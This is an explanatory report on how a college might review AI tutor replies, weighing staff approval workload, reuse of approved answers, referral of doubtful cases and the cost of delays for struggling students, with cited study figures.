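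An AI tutor can tell a student where to find a lecture recording without human review, because the student will discover a wrong link in seconds. It can also provide practice problems from a checked collection without review. "Is my equation right?" needs more care, because the student cannot tell whether the tutor's reply is correct and may hand in the answer an hour later. An examiner must decide grades, and a military college should not let the tutor answer questions about handling explosives.

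Approving only the replies to questions that ask for confirmation would take staff much less time than approving every reply, but the workload would still be substantial. If 11.3 per cent of the questions in the 300-student example asked for confirmation, as in the cybersecurity course, staff would have to approve about 8,100 replies. At two minutes each, this would take some 270 hours, compared with 2,400 hours for approving every reply.

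The wording of a question does not always show how much is at stake. "Why is it sine here?" may come from a curious student in week two or from one revising an hour before the exam. A slightly wrong explanation also matters more when 200 students receive it. The college should therefore base the categories on the course calendar as well as the wording, and hold more replies in the days before an assessment.

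### Reusing approved answers

Once a lecturer has approved an answer, the software can send it to other students who ask the same question. If the lecturer spends five minutes on an answer that 200 students need, that is 1.5 seconds per student, and only the first student has to wait.

Georgia State University tried a similar approach before language models were common in teaching. Its chatbot, TA Pounce, drew only on prescreened information in two large introductory courses. Sparks (2023) reports in *An AI Teaching Assistant Boosted College Students' Success* that students who used it were 5 to 6 percentage points more likely to earn at least a B than the comparison group. Among women in microeconomics, 72 per cent of users earned an A or B, compared with 60 per cent of the control group.

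The result shows that a tool with checked answers can help many students, but the answers may not account for all of the benefit. Pounce also contacted students about their courses without being asked, and much of its help was with getting through the semester rather than understanding the subject. Students who chose to use it may also have been more motivated.

Reusing an approved answer is riskier when the question is about a student's own work. Software that matches questions by embedding looks for similar meaning, so if the match is too loose, a student who asks "Is cos 20° right here?" would get the answer to "Is sin 20° right here?" Reuse is safest for deadlines, definitions and common conceptual questions, with the original question shown above the answer so that students can check that it matches their own. Each answer also needs an expiry date so that students aren't given last year's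 deadline as a lecturer-approved answer.

### Referring uncertain cases to staff

The software can also answer most questions itself and pass doubtful ones to a person. It might refer a question when its search finds no relevant course material, when two models give conflicting assessments of the draft answer, or when the student asks for a human.

The saving depends on whether the referred replies contain more than their share of the errors. Suppose 200 of 10,000 replies are wrong, and the software refers 1,500 replies that contain 120 of the errors. Reviewers who notice 60 per cent of errors would catch 72 and leave 128. They would have to read 6,000 replies chosen at random to catch as many. If the software is no better than chance at picking doubtful replies, the 1,500 contain only 30 errors, and reviewers catch 18 and leave 182.

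A language model can state something false fluently and consistently, so the real figure could be close to the bad case. The automatic reviewer in DeanLLM agreed with human coders on hallucinations only moderately better than chance. A college can measure the figure in its own course by auditing a random sample of the replies that the software did not refer. If those contain errors almost as often as the referred ones, the referral rule is delaying replies with little benefit.

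A member of staff also has to be available to receive the question. A student on a ship may wait two days for a reply, so a checked hint in the meantime matters even more.

### Who pays for more checking, and for less

A rule that a person must approve every reply protects students only when someone is available to do it. At a college with no evening staff, the rule effectively closes the tutor at five o'clock. The student with the car problem goes to bed confused or asks a general chatbot without access to the course material. Students with a well-informed friend or parent lose the least. For the others, an AI tutor that is usually right may be the only help they can get, and in Fischer and colleagues' experiment, students who knew less at the start were among those who gained the most.

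Those students are the least able to notice when the tutor is wrong. In the Munich mock exam, comments on incorrect answers contained errors about four times as often as comments on correct ones. The larger losses among first-generation students at Maryland raise the same concern about who bears the risk, though that trial did not test who spots errors, and most of the students never used the tutor.

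A rough calculation shows how the balance can shift. Suppose a correct reply gains a student one point and a wrong one loses her five. Approval corrects 60 per cent of wrong replies, but half of the approved replies arrive too late to help or harm her. The first row uses the Munich error rate for comments on correct answers, and the second uses the rate for comments on incorrect answers.

| Share of drafts that are wrong | Average value, sent at once | Average value, approved first |
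|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 11% | 0.34 | 0.37 |

At the lower Munich rate, students would lose almost half the benefit if they had to wait for staff approval. At the higher rate, sending replies at once and waiting for approval would be about equally good. Sending at once would be better in both rows if a wrong reply subtracted only two points, while approval would be better in both if staff replied within minutes.

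The values are invented, but a college can measure the error rate and how many replies arrive too late. It should measure both separately for struggling students, because a class-wide average would make immediate replies look safer for these students than they are.
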